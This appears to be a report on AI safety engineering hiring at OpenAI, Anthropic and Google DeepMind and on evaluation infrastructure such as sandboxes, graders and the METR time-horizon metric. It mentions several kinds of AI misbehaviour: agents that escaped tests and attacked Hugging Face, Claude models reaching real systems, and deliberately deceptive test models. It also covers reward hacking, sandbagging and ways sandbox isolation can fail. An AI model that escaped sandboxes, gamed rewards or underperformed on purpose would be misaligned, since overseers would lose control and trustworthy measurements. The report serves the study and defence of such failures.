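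Piskala also argues that teams lose time and knowledge when a scientist hands an idea to an engineer. In one of his examples, many GPUs train a model together and have to share their results regularly, which can slow the training down. A systems engineer might speed up the communication, while a machine learning researcher might change the method so that the GPUs share results less often. Someone who understands both options can compare them before the team spends a month on the worse one.

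That is a good argument for hiring people who know both fields, but a weaker one for a single title. Sharing the title "member of technical staff" doesn't teach a scientist to write training code. Anthropic's hiring supports this. In 2025 it still saw no boundary between research and engineering, but it said that most of its candidates were strong in only one of them, or had either a lot of experience or little. It therefore tailored its interviews to the two groups and told people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, because they would do much better.

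Anthropic separates the interviews for research engineers and research scientists but not their work, which seems the most sensible arrangement. Applicants face a test that suits their experience, and nobody needs a new title to propose an experiment. Promotion remains a problem, because a company with one title needs a standard that gives proper credit to someone whose best work is a reliable evaluation system rather than a paper.

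### Whether the title changes the work

In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team advertised separately for a scientist and an engineer, so the two roles can be compared almost directly. *Research Scientist, Interpretability* lists four duties: developing methods for understanding language models, designing and running experiments, building infrastructure, and communicating results. The engineer's advertisement lists the same four, with infrastructure first and developing methods third. The main difference was the experience required. The scientist needed a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability, while the engineer needed significant software experience and a wish to learn about interpretability.

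As Anthropic described them, the research engineer's and research scientist's jobs were nearly identical in 2024 but noticeably different by January 2026. The scientist kept the same four duties and was now also responsible for analysing new features and circuits (groups of features that work together). The engineer still implemented and analysed experiments but no longer developed methods for understanding models. The engineer's other duties concerned efficient workflows, tools and infrastructure, and the company now wanted five to ten or more years of experience building software. The team's growing need for infrastructure probably explains the change better than the titles do.

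Anthropic's alignment team, by contrast, changed the job title without changing the job. Anthropic turned the 2024 post for a "Research Engineer" into one for a "Research Engineer / Scientist" but kept the same opening description and six projects. It still refers to the successful applicant as "a Research Engineer on Alignment Science".

Advertisements show only what an employer plans for a post, and the work may turn out differently. Piskala cites one new research scientist at Meta who had an essentially standard software engineering interview and expected to write mostly backend software and tools. This is one person's account from outside AI safety, but it shows that a job title can be a poor guide to the work.

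Anthropic says that all its papers have engineers among their authors, often in first place, and cites this as evidence that its engineers do real research. This suggests that engineers there get credit for research, but not that they get it because they share a title with scientists. DeepMind had an engineer as last author on a paper while it still used separate titles for the two roles.

Piskala concludes that blurring the roles "has proven to be a competitive advantage", but he acknowledges that he did not measure differences in outcomes between organisations and that his public sources can be aspirational. Supporting his conclusion would require comparing similar teams, or one team before and after it changed its titles, and recording who proposed each experiment, who wrote the code and how long each result took.

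A count of vacancies by title can therefore miss safety jobs as well as include the wrong ones. A search for "research engineer" would have found OpenAI's Superalignment post in 2023 but would miss its misalignment post in 2026, even though that job also involves building evaluations and the infrastructure to run them.

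## Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind open safety engineering posts

A laboratory usually opens a safety engineering post because it has started a research programme and needs people to run the experiments, because its own rules commit it to testing new models, or because its models are already in use and someone has to stop them doing harm. Many vacancies also open because the previous employee left. The reason for a post affects how long the work lasts and whether the company has to recruit anyone to do it.

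### Research programmes

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how quickly a research programme can create and lose engineering jobs. In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They worried that the usual training methods depend on people judging what a model produces, and people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them.

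The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, then use enormous amounts of computing power to scale up its work. The team would need to train this system using other AI models to help judge it, then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. An engineer might, for example, train a model to hide a flaw in one of every hundred programs it writes, then give it to colleagues who don't know about the flaw. If their tools miss it, the tools need to be improved. Somebody has to build the flawed model, the tools and a fair way to compare them, then repeat the process with a better-hidden flaw.

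OpenAI wanted machine learning experts for this work even if they had never worked on alignment. Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, reported two days after the launch that the company was recruiting a research engineer, a research scientist and a research manager. By August, Leike expected to hire at least ten people before the end of the year, and perhaps more in later years. According to Business Insider's *Want to get a job at OpenAI?* (2023), he told the 80,000 Hours Podcast that candidates had to be able to code, understand machine learning and think critically, but did not need a doctorate or experience in AI safety. He was looking above all for people who knew how to develop machine learning models.

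Besides writing training code, OpenAI wanted the engineers to build the interfaces paid workers would use to assess the models, manage large interpretability datasets, and investigate cases where training on a reward made a model's answers worse. It told applicants they would have to balance quick research against the stability of "a complex long-lived project".

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. If Leike had made his ten hires, they would have been a large part of that group.

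The programme had also been short of computing power. At its launch in July 2023, OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's share of OpenAI's total would therefore shrink as the company bought more chips. If the total doubled, the share would fall to 10%. Crouse mistakenly took the promise to mean 20% of the total.

Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to even the smaller amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told him that the team got a far smaller allocation through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. One said that nobody had ever explained whether the 20% meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. These sources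 were anonymous and disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their main claim.

An engineer can write the code for a large training run without GPUs but can't test whether it works. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. By then, more GPUs would probably have helped the team more than another engineer. OpenAI opened real vacancies on the team in 2023 but never gave the programme as much computing power as it had promised.

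By contrast, when Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team began hiring in February 2025, Rohin Shah said that people were by far its biggest bottleneck and that computing power was not holding back any current project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work.) He estimated that a given percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. He limited this to increases of less than 25%, because when a team grows too fast, each new person can make it worse. This is one manager's guess in a recruitment post, but it is unusually specific about the value of extra staff.

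The first hires in that round were to be mainly engineers, with a more even split between engineers and scientists later in the year. One of the groups with vacancies was a small engineering team that supports the other safety researchers. Shah acknowledged that experiments at Google took longer to repeat than those he had run during his doctorate, and that the software libraries broke more often, which he attributed mostly to the size of the experiments. On Google's systems, he wrote, everything is "medium hard", including things that are easy or impossible elsewhere. Engineers who simplify the tasks that are easy elsewhere save time for every researcher on the team.

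Shah also listed six things he hoped the team would finish by the end of 2025 and guessed that it would manage four or five. One was to show that debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic and difficult task. Google DeepMind's August 2026 debate experiment, which used mathematics problems, looks very much like an attempt at this. It came out about eighteen months after the hiring round, so the work took longer than Shah had hoped even though the team gave priority to hiring engineers.

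He did not say how large the team was, but around ten of its members were spending substantial time mentoring outside researchers.

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Superalignment team is Alignment Science. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the team's blog and the Frontier Red Team's blog as places where the company publishes research on future risks, such as AI systems doing AI research by themselves. Alignment Science was still recruiting engineers for the same six projects in 2026 as in 2024, whereas Superalignment disbanded within a year of opening its research engineer post.

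At OpenAI, the work moved closer to the products. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set out an approach that Kahn describes as emphasizing tests of models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. One current post that includes alignment work, *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, is in Safety Systems, the part of the company that makes sure its best models are safe to release. The researcher improves AI monitors that watch for misuse and misalignment, and designs the process red teams use to attack the whole safety system. OpenAI's misalignment researchers, who build demonstrations of how AI could go wrong, do something closer to what Superalignment planned.

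### Rules that require tests

All three laboratories have published rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail, but each commits the company to watching for these capabilities in its models and taking precautions when they appear.

A rule of this kind leads directly to engineering work. Suppose a company promises to tighten security once a model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. Somebody first has to break that ability into steps, such as renting a server, moving very large files and restarting the program. An engineer then builds a simulated cloud provider for the model to use. The test has to run many times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The engineer also has to check why attempts failed,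 since a model that never rents a server may be incapable of it, or the payment page may have been broken. The company has to repeat the test for each new model, and probably needs a harder one if the last model nearly passed.

*Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)*, an undated Anthropic job advertisement that is probably from 2024, sought engineers to design and run tests showing when a model had crossed into a higher AI Safety Level. Anthropic's policy at the time sorted models into these levels, and a model reaching a higher one would commit the company to stricter safety and security measures. The work covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models acting autonomously.

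Anthropic was hiring only for the autonomy area, where the engineer would build test environments and work out suitable tasks with outside experts. It gave priority to people who could start as soon as possible. It also wanted experience of managing research programmes with dozens of experts, many from outside machine learning, which is a demanding requirement for a job that also involves writing Python. Outside experts are needed because an engineer can't tell alone whether a model's answer about a virus is dangerous, so a biologist has to help write the questions and the marking scheme.

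When a model reaches a threshold, the rule creates a second round of vacancies because the company has to build the promised protections. *Come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a recruitment post, gives the risk of very significant harm by bad actors as the reason Anthropic had switched on its level 3 protections and needed more machine learning staff. Anthropic was filling several roles at different levels of seniority, and applicants needed a strong machine learning background but no experience in safety. Leike had asked for much the same qualifications about two years earlier, for a research programme with quite different aims.

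OpenAI's Preparedness team has had a less settled history. OpenAI set it up in October 2023 to study the worst things its most advanced models might do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), the team originally covered persuasion, cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy or adapt themselves. It later took on more. In an undated advertisement, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, OpenAI says the team tracks models' tendency towards misalignment as well as their abilities, and seeks someone to work out how people might lose control of an AI system. The threat modeller decides which dangers the tests should cover and technical colleagues build them, so testing rules also create jobs for people who are not engineers.

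The team's first head was Aleksander Madry of MIT, whom OpenAI moved to work on AI reasoning in mid-2024. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reports that two senior executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, then took over. Weng later left the company, and Quiñonero Candela moved to run recruiting in 2025. That left Preparedness without a permanent head, and OpenAI advertised for one in December 2025.

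In *Head of Preparedness*, OpenAI wanted one person to lead its work on tests, threat models and protections. The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" and work with many other people across the company. The tests had to be precise, reliable and able to keep up with "rapid product cycles". A laboratory that releases models more often has to test more often, even if its rules stay the same. Because so much of the work involved other teams, the size of the Preparedness team would have been a poor guide to how many engineers OpenAI needed for the work.

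Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had taken the job. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, notes that he came from one of Anthropic's safety teams. The post took at most about two months to fill, a limit that outsiders can rarely establish for a laboratory's safety posts. Because the post was exceptionally well paid and well publicised, the speed is weak evidence of how quickly ordinary engineering vacancies are filled.

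Scandinaro's career is an example of laboratories hiring from one another. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind until May 2025 and then a member of technical staff at Anthropic until he joined OpenAI, so he worked for all three companies within a year. When one laboratory hires from another, it fills its own vacancy but may create one at the other, and the number of people in the field stays the same.

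He led Preparedness for about six months. On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it the next day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, sets out both accounts, which differ less than they seem to. In both, separate senior people now deal with biological risks and with cybersecurity. OpenAI said that these leaders, along with one for AI that improves itself, all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and that this arrangement is still the Preparedness team. In her original article, written before OpenAI replied, Constantin had concluded that no single team was still responsible for the risks as a whole. She also found no sign that anyone had lost their job.

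The change may make little practical difference to engineers at first. An engineer who built cybersecurity tests in July could have kept building them in August, under a manager who knew more about cybersecurity. The risk is in tests that cover more than one subject. If a model could break into a laboratory's computers and use what it found to help make a pathogen, the cybersecurity and biology groups might each test only their own part of the problem.

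Google DeepMind recruits for similar work under the name Frontier Safety Risk Assessment. In early 2025 its safety team had two halves, one of which wrote the Frontier Safety Framework and put it into practice across Google. That year's plans included tests of whether a model could reason about its own situation or act without anyone noticing, and monitors for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. This half had less freedom to choose projects, probably because someone has to build the tests for a company's published rules even if the work isn't interesting.

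### Products and incidents

Some users will misuse a model, and they change their methods when a company blocks them. Anthropic set up a new team for this problem, Safeguards Labs, and was recruiting research engineers for it in July 2026. Anthropic's *Research Engineer (Senior Staff+), Safeguards Labs* (2026) describes a small team that tests new defences and passes the good ones to the teams that run them permanently.

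The work starts with records of how people use Claude. An engineer might notice that a group of accounts is sending similar requests in slightly different words, as if one person controlled them all. The engineer builds a detector, tries it on old conversations and counts how many innocent users it would have flagged. If the results are good, the detector runs on a small part of live traffic before a production team takes it over. Anthropic expects engineers to decide for themselves when an idea is ready and when to drop it.

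Anthropic gives no headcount for Safeguards Labs but says it wants about three researchers for every software engineer. It presumably counts research engineers as researchers, because they define the team's research agenda. If so, a team of eight might have only two people with the title of software engineer, plus several research engineers who spend most of the day writing code.

Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team also brings research closer to use. Interpretability research may produce cheaper safeguards as well as explanations. One of the safety team's goals for 2025 was to have safeguards ready that used a model's internal activations and beat those based only on its behaviour, even if only on speed or cost. A company can have a second model read every conversation, but then it has to pay for two models. A small detector that reads the first model's activations adds very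 little cost, because the model has already computed them. An engineer has to fit the detector into the system that serves millions of users without slowing down the replies, which researchers don't have to do for a paper.

Anthropic's recruitment for this kind of work seems to have been substantial in the summer of 2026. The OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, puts the number at 32 safety and security specialists, who would work to prevent misuse for weapons, cybercrime and fraud. This is weak evidence of demand for engineers in particular, because an AI system wrote the summary and "specialists" could include investigators and weapons experts who write no code.

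An incident can also create jobs outside engineering. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI was advertising several jobs explaining its safety efforts to the public, according to Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety*. One involved shaping how the company communicated its technical safety work.

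The largest response by any of the three companies was to reassign staff rather than open vacancies. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers had also stopped training new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams had paused most new features.

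Anthropic began the effort in early April, before that summer's incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during tests, although the date of the statement makes it look like a response to them. The company had concluded that its model Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, that its own staff were using AI agents on a scale its monitoring could not handle, and that it was building infrastructure faster than it could secure it. A good product engineer could pick up most of the work. The company cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to its model weights and customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired old systems. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal job, and most had done so by early summer.

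Few hiring rounds could match the scale of this demand for engineers. If all 150 worked full time on it for ten weeks, they put in as much time as about 29 people would in a year. None of it would show up in a count of job advertisements. Anthropic also gave up most of its new product features to get the work done. That is a much bigger sacrifice than placing an advertisement, and good evidence that managers thought the work was urgent.

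Hiring would probably have been too slow. Google DeepMind told applicants in 2026 that its process usually takes at least a couple of months, and a successful candidate may then have to give notice. If Anthropic's process takes about as long, people who applied in early April would have arrived as the first teams were finishing.

It is less clear whether this was demand for research engineers. Blocking outgoing traffic requires knowledge of networks but no experimental design. Anthropic does not say how many researchers moved, or how many of the 150 worked on security rather than reliability or privacy. The transfer does show that a laboratory with hundreds of engineers can meet a sudden need from its own staff, at least when the need is for common skills, whereas a small institute with no product teams has nobody to transfer.

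That spring Anthropic had a second problem, closer to research. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are tasks with an automatic way of scoring the result. A loophole in the scoring can lead to reward hacking. Anthropic had software to flag suspicious environments, but a person had to check each one, and the company was producing environments faster than people could check and fix them. So in April it froze all changes for about a month. Some teams rebuilt the software and the review process while those who had made the environments tested and fixed them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for training and allowed them back only after they were repaired.

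So Anthropic had more safety engineering to do than its people could manage. It stopped other work to catch up, but did not catch up fully. Reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, and the security effort had largely overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran. After the July incidents came to light, Anthropic added a system that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test and moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation, but it does not mention hiring anyone to do this.

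### Whether the posts last

Some of the Superalignment team's work continued after OpenAI closed the team. Its engineers in 2023 were expected to study how AI systems could help people supervise other AI systems, which the Safety Oversight team now researches. They were also expected to train deceptive models as test cases, and the misalignment researchers now do similar work. The Safety Oversight post does not mention two other parts of the team's work, interpretability and the automation of alignment research, though other teams may well do both.

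OpenAI's hiring requirements have changed more than the work. Leike was happy to hire a strong machine learning engineer who was new to safety. For Safety Oversight, OpenAI looks for at least four years in AI safety and four in research engineering, and its misalignment post also asks for four years of relevant experience. These may be unusually senior roles, and applicants don't always need every listed qualification. Still, an engineer who could have joined Superalignment from an ordinary machine learning job in 2023 would look underqualified for either role.

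OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams often. In July 2026 its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put them under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a head of research twice in less than two years. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, that the company dissolved between the end of Superalignment and the disputed end of Preparedness.

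In most of these cases where the outcome is known, people kept their jobs. OpenAI found other work for the Superalignment staff, and Scandinaro moved on to the risks of self-improving AI, part of what he was hired to prepare for. In a more worrying case, Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported on 9 October that OpenAI had dismissed staff involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. If OpenAI advertises for their replacements, its vacancies will rise without any increase in its demand for safety work.

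Google DeepMind has been steadier, with a team working on AGI safety since 2016. The current team grew out of two earlier alignment teams. By 2026 it said it had less freedom to tailor jobs to the people it hired, because it had taken on more ongoing responsibilities. It also expected to put a growing share of its effort into applying its research. A team that began as a research programme is therefore taking on duties that come with rules and products, which are harder to drop when a project ends.

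A programme can also continue when it has no vacancies. When Anthropic advertised for engineers to test models for autonomy, it also described sample projects on biology and cyberattacks but marked both as "not currently hiring". The policy still covered all three areas. Anthropic may simply have had enough people working on biology, so an outsider could not conclude from the advertisement alone that it had lost interest in biological weapons.

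Posts with recurring work seem most likely to last. A company that promises to test its models must test each new one, and people keep trying to misuse a product for as long as it is on sale. Superalignment had a four-year goal and depended heavily on one sponsor. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win it computing power, and he played no part in directing it after November 2023. Preparedness had both recurring tests and published rules, but the rules seem to have protected the testing better than the team, whose leadership OpenAI changed several times before splitting its work by subject.

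Future work may also extend beyond the safety teams. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and the company expects many of them to need large efforts across its teams. If it meets those goals the way it did in the spring of 2026, people originally hired to build products will do much of the engineering.

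## What evaluation organisations need engineers to build

Evaluators mainly need engineers to build evaluation infrastructure and the tests that run on it. This infrastructure is the software and computing systems that run tests, isolate the model, record its actions and score the results. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures how much AI models can do by themselves. It is a third-party evaluator, which means it tests models that other organisations develop. Its *Platform Engineer, Intern*, an advertisement for posts starting in August 2026, describes nearly everything at METR as running on one platform for this infrastructure.

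### The parts of an agent evaluation

A test of a chatbot needs only its replies. In an agent evaluation, the model also uses tools and acts on a computer, sometimes for hours. Suppose the task is to break into a simulated company server and find a secret phrase in one of its files. The evaluation needs these parts:

| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Task environment | Instructions, files and a set-up script | A simulated server with the secret phrase on it |
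| Sandbox | A command from the model | The command's output, or an error message |
| Agent scaffold | The model's reply | A command for the sandbox, then a new prompt with the result |
| Scheduler | A list of tasks, models and settings | Runs that start in parallel and restart after a failure |
| Log | Every message, command and error | A transcript of the whole run |
| Grader | The model's answer, or the files it leaves behind | A score |
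| Transcript review | Transcripts | Reasons for success or failure, and a list of suspect runs |

Inspect, AISI's open-source toolkit, has a place for each of these, and its documentation lists many of the ways they can fail.

The task environment can change even when the evaluation team hasn't edited it. Its software usually comes from an image, which is a saved copy of an operating system and programs. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a standard image name can refer to different software after the publisher releases an update. A model tested in May might then face a server without the security flaw that another model exploited in March. To prevent this, the engineer specifies an exact version of the image and decides when to change it.

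A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where a model can act without reaching real systems. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that the institute built its own sandboxes because existing ones were too limited. Some ran Python code securely but cut the model off from the internet or files. AISI considers three kinds of isolation for each test: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over a network. Engineers can run ordinary tests in containers, which start quickly but share the host computer's operating system. AISI offers virtual machines for dangerous tests, which have their own operating systems and are harder to escape from.

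A mistake in the network settings can easily break isolation. Inspect's default configuration file blocks all network access. An engineer who wants to add a second computer for the model to attack has to write a new file, which replaces the default one and removes the block. Docker, the container software, then gives the sandbox outbound internet access unless the engineer blocks it again. The test would still run and produce a plausible score, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed.

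Sandboxes can also give the model misleading output. If a command prints more than 10 megabytes, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the end of the output and report success, so a model that searches a huge file might never see the line it needs. Engineers also need to handle errors according to their cause. If the model tries to open a file without permission, Inspect returns the error to the model, because a human attacker would see the same message and try something else. If the connection to the sandbox breaks, Inspect marks the run as an error without showing the model, because the fault is the evaluator's.

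The agent scaffold is the program that connects the model to its tools. It reads the model's reply, passes any command to the sandbox, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for its next step. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is an hour and hundreds of runs share a connection to the model. A model that spends 25 minutes in a queue has only 35 minutes to work, so it will look weaker than it would without the wait. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a separate limit that excludes time spent waiting for a connection or a free sandbox.

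The scheduler decides which runs to start and restarts the ones that fail. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, Inspect retries up to ten times by default and keeps completed runs, but it has to match an old result to the right task before reusing it. If an engineer relies on automatic numbering and shuffles the tasks in a way Inspect does not detect, task 17 may be a different problem after the restart.

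If the whole program crashes, some completed runs may not have reached the log yet. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains how to recover them from a separate database, which Inspect keeps for three days.

To check for the secret phrase, the grader only has to search the model's answer. When a second model does the grading, UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats that model as the measuring instrument. If Inspect can't parse the grading model's verdict, it leaves the run unscored and records that the grader failed, because a zero would count the grader's mistake against the model being tested.

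Even a correct score does not show why a model failed, or whether it succeeded in the wrong way, for instance by finding the phrase in a set-up file that an engineer forgot to delete. Transcripts usually show what happened, but there are too many to read. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text.

AISI therefore built Inspect Scout, which runs automated scanners over transcripts. One AISI example uses a model to check whether a misconfigured environment prevented the agent from finishing its task. METR's *Running Scout Scans* includes scanners for broken environments, reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Scanners also make mistakes, so somebody has to compare their results with a careful human reading. CAISI, AISI and other evaluators have written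 a joint paper on how to do this, and NIST describes the method as a loop in which engineers design a scanner, check it and revise it.

### A run of 9,000 attempts

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks and wants five attempts at each, from three models under three settings, such as different limits on how long a model may reason. That makes

$$200 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 = 9{,}000 \text{ runs.}$$

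If a run takes two hours on average, the evaluation needs 18,000 hours of sandbox time. With 300 sandboxes in parallel, it takes 60 hours, or two and a half days. This is a minimum, because it assumes no sandbox is idle. If the scheduler leaves the longest tasks until last, most sandboxes will sit idle while a few runs finish.

By default, Inspect allows two Docker sandboxes for each processor, so this evaluation's 300 sandboxes would need 150 processors, far more than a laptop has. UK AISI also advises engineers to change Docker's network settings before running more than about 30 containers at once.

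Suppose that 2% of the runs, or 180, fail because a container runs out of memory or a connection breaks. Long runs are more likely to fail this way, just as long replies are more likely to time out, so these failures could skew the scores, whereas losing a random 2% would hardly change them.

Suppose 160 of the tasks take one hour and 40 take six, which keeps the average at two hours. There are then 7,200 short runs and 1,800 long ones. Every model has a true success rate of 80% on the short tasks and 20% on the long ones, or 68% overall. If all 180 failures hit long runs, the evaluator loses 10% of the long runs. Inspect normally leaves failed runs unscored, so the long tasks count for less and the overall score rises to 69%.

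The error is larger if the failures also affect one model more than the others, perhaps because its replies are slow and its runs last longer. Each model has 3,000 runs, 600 of them long. If one model suffers all 180 failures, it loses 30% of its long runs and its score rises to 71%, which makes it appear three points better than two equally good models. If the evaluator counts the lost runs as failed attempts, its score falls to 67% and it appears slightly worse than the others.

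Scores on the long tasks alone can be even further off. A model that is stuck may stop early, while one that is making progress keeps going and is more likely to be running when something breaks. In the extreme case where all 180 lost runs would have succeeded, the combined score on long tasks would fall from 20% to 11%.

The obvious solution is to repeat the lost runs. All 180 would fit in the 300 sandboxes at once, so this would take about six more hours. It works well if the failures had nothing to do with what the model did. UK AISI warns, however, that repeating runs can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a bug crashes the scaffold whenever a model sends a badly formed command, which happens in 40% of the attempts at a long task. All of these attempts were going to fail anyway. If the evaluator repeats each crashed attempt once, the success rate becomes

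$$0.20 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.28.$$

The extra chances raised the model's score from 20% to 28% without any change in its ability. The institute advises evaluators to check whether the results of repeated runs differ noticeably from the rest.

A simple error limit might miss all of this. Engineers can set how many errors Inspect allows before it marks an evaluation as failed. One of the institute's examples sets the limit at 10%, so a 2% failure rate would pass with only a warning. A better check would take little code, but somebody has to realise that failures need to be counted separately for each model and for short and long tasks.

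### METR's change of platform

METR has to run evaluations like this on old and new models alike, because its best-known measure compares them over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR measures length by how long a task takes a human expert. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then fits a curve for each model that relates success to the logarithm of this human time. One way to write the curve is

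$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human, $k$ sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. METR expects a model with a two-hour horizon to complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

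METR built its own platform, Vivaria, in 2023. In January 2026 METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced that it had moved to Inspect and enlarged its set of tasks. Either change could have affected the results, so METR tested five models on both platforms using only the old tasks. It got these 50% time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
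| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For Opus 4.5, the plausible range for the Vivaria estimate was 104 to 1,285 minutes. But when METR compared the scores task by task, it found that GPT-4o and o3 had done significantly better on Vivaria. It suspects that these models were sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts. With the new tasks, three models scored almost the same on both platforms, and METR concluded that the change of platform explained relatively little of the change in its estimates.

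If METR had skipped this comparison, few outsiders would have noticed, but nobody could have told whether a newer model's higher score came from the model or from the new software.

The move also made some old results harder to repeat. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some models were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. METR left out others because they were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend.

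METR still needed platform engineers after it adopted Inspect, and built another system, Hawk, on top of it. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, a researcher lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination on cloud computers. It also manages the passwords for the companies' models and stores results in a searchable database. Hawk controls who may use each model or read its logs, which matters because an evaluator may be testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. If somebody corrects a score by hand, Hawk records the change.

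The scale of these systems has also grown. METR's *Engineering lead*, an undated advertisement that is probably from 2023, describes a system for running a hundred agents in parallel. METR's *DevOps Engineer*, from the Vivaria period, mentions hundreds of containers running at once. By March 2026, when METR (2026) advertised for a Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer, the figure was many thousands. One agent can use several containers, so these figures do not measure the growth in testing exactly. One good scheduler can manage thousands of containers, so the number of engineers METR needs does not have to grow at the same rate. But mistakes that an engineer could once fix by hand now need an automatic solution.

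### Too few long tasks

Better infrastructure can't make up for a lack of suitable tests. In January 2026 METR had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14 of 170 in its earlier set. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

This matters because fitting the curve requires tasks that a model sometimes fails. If a model completes nearly everything, METR can't tell whether its success rate falls to half on ten-hour tasks or forty-hour ones. In January, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. That range was still very wide, but adding long tasks had narrowed it. The upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, compared with 4.4 times under the old tasks.

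By August 2026 METR considered the measure close to saturation, the point at which the best models pass too many of the tasks for the test to tell them apart. METR's advertisement that month for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* says it was working on a replacement, Time Horizon 2.0. METR expected to be running it on models over the following 6 to 18 months.

Writing a long task is much harder than writing a long question. Suppose an engineer wants a two-day task in which the model has to make a slow image-processing program run five times faster without changing its results. The engineer has to write a realistic program that is slow for reasons an expert could find. The grader has to accept any legitimate improvement, including ones the engineer hasn't thought of. It also has to reject a program that just looks up stored results for the test images, because that program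 would be fast but useless on any other image. The engineer therefore has to keep some test images where the model can't read them.

Testing the task is slow too. If a fault appears only after 14 hours of work, the engineer may need most of a day to reproduce it. METR's experience suggests that such faults are common. When it updated its task set, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to reward-hack, or the scoring had errors. Some changes affected only the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

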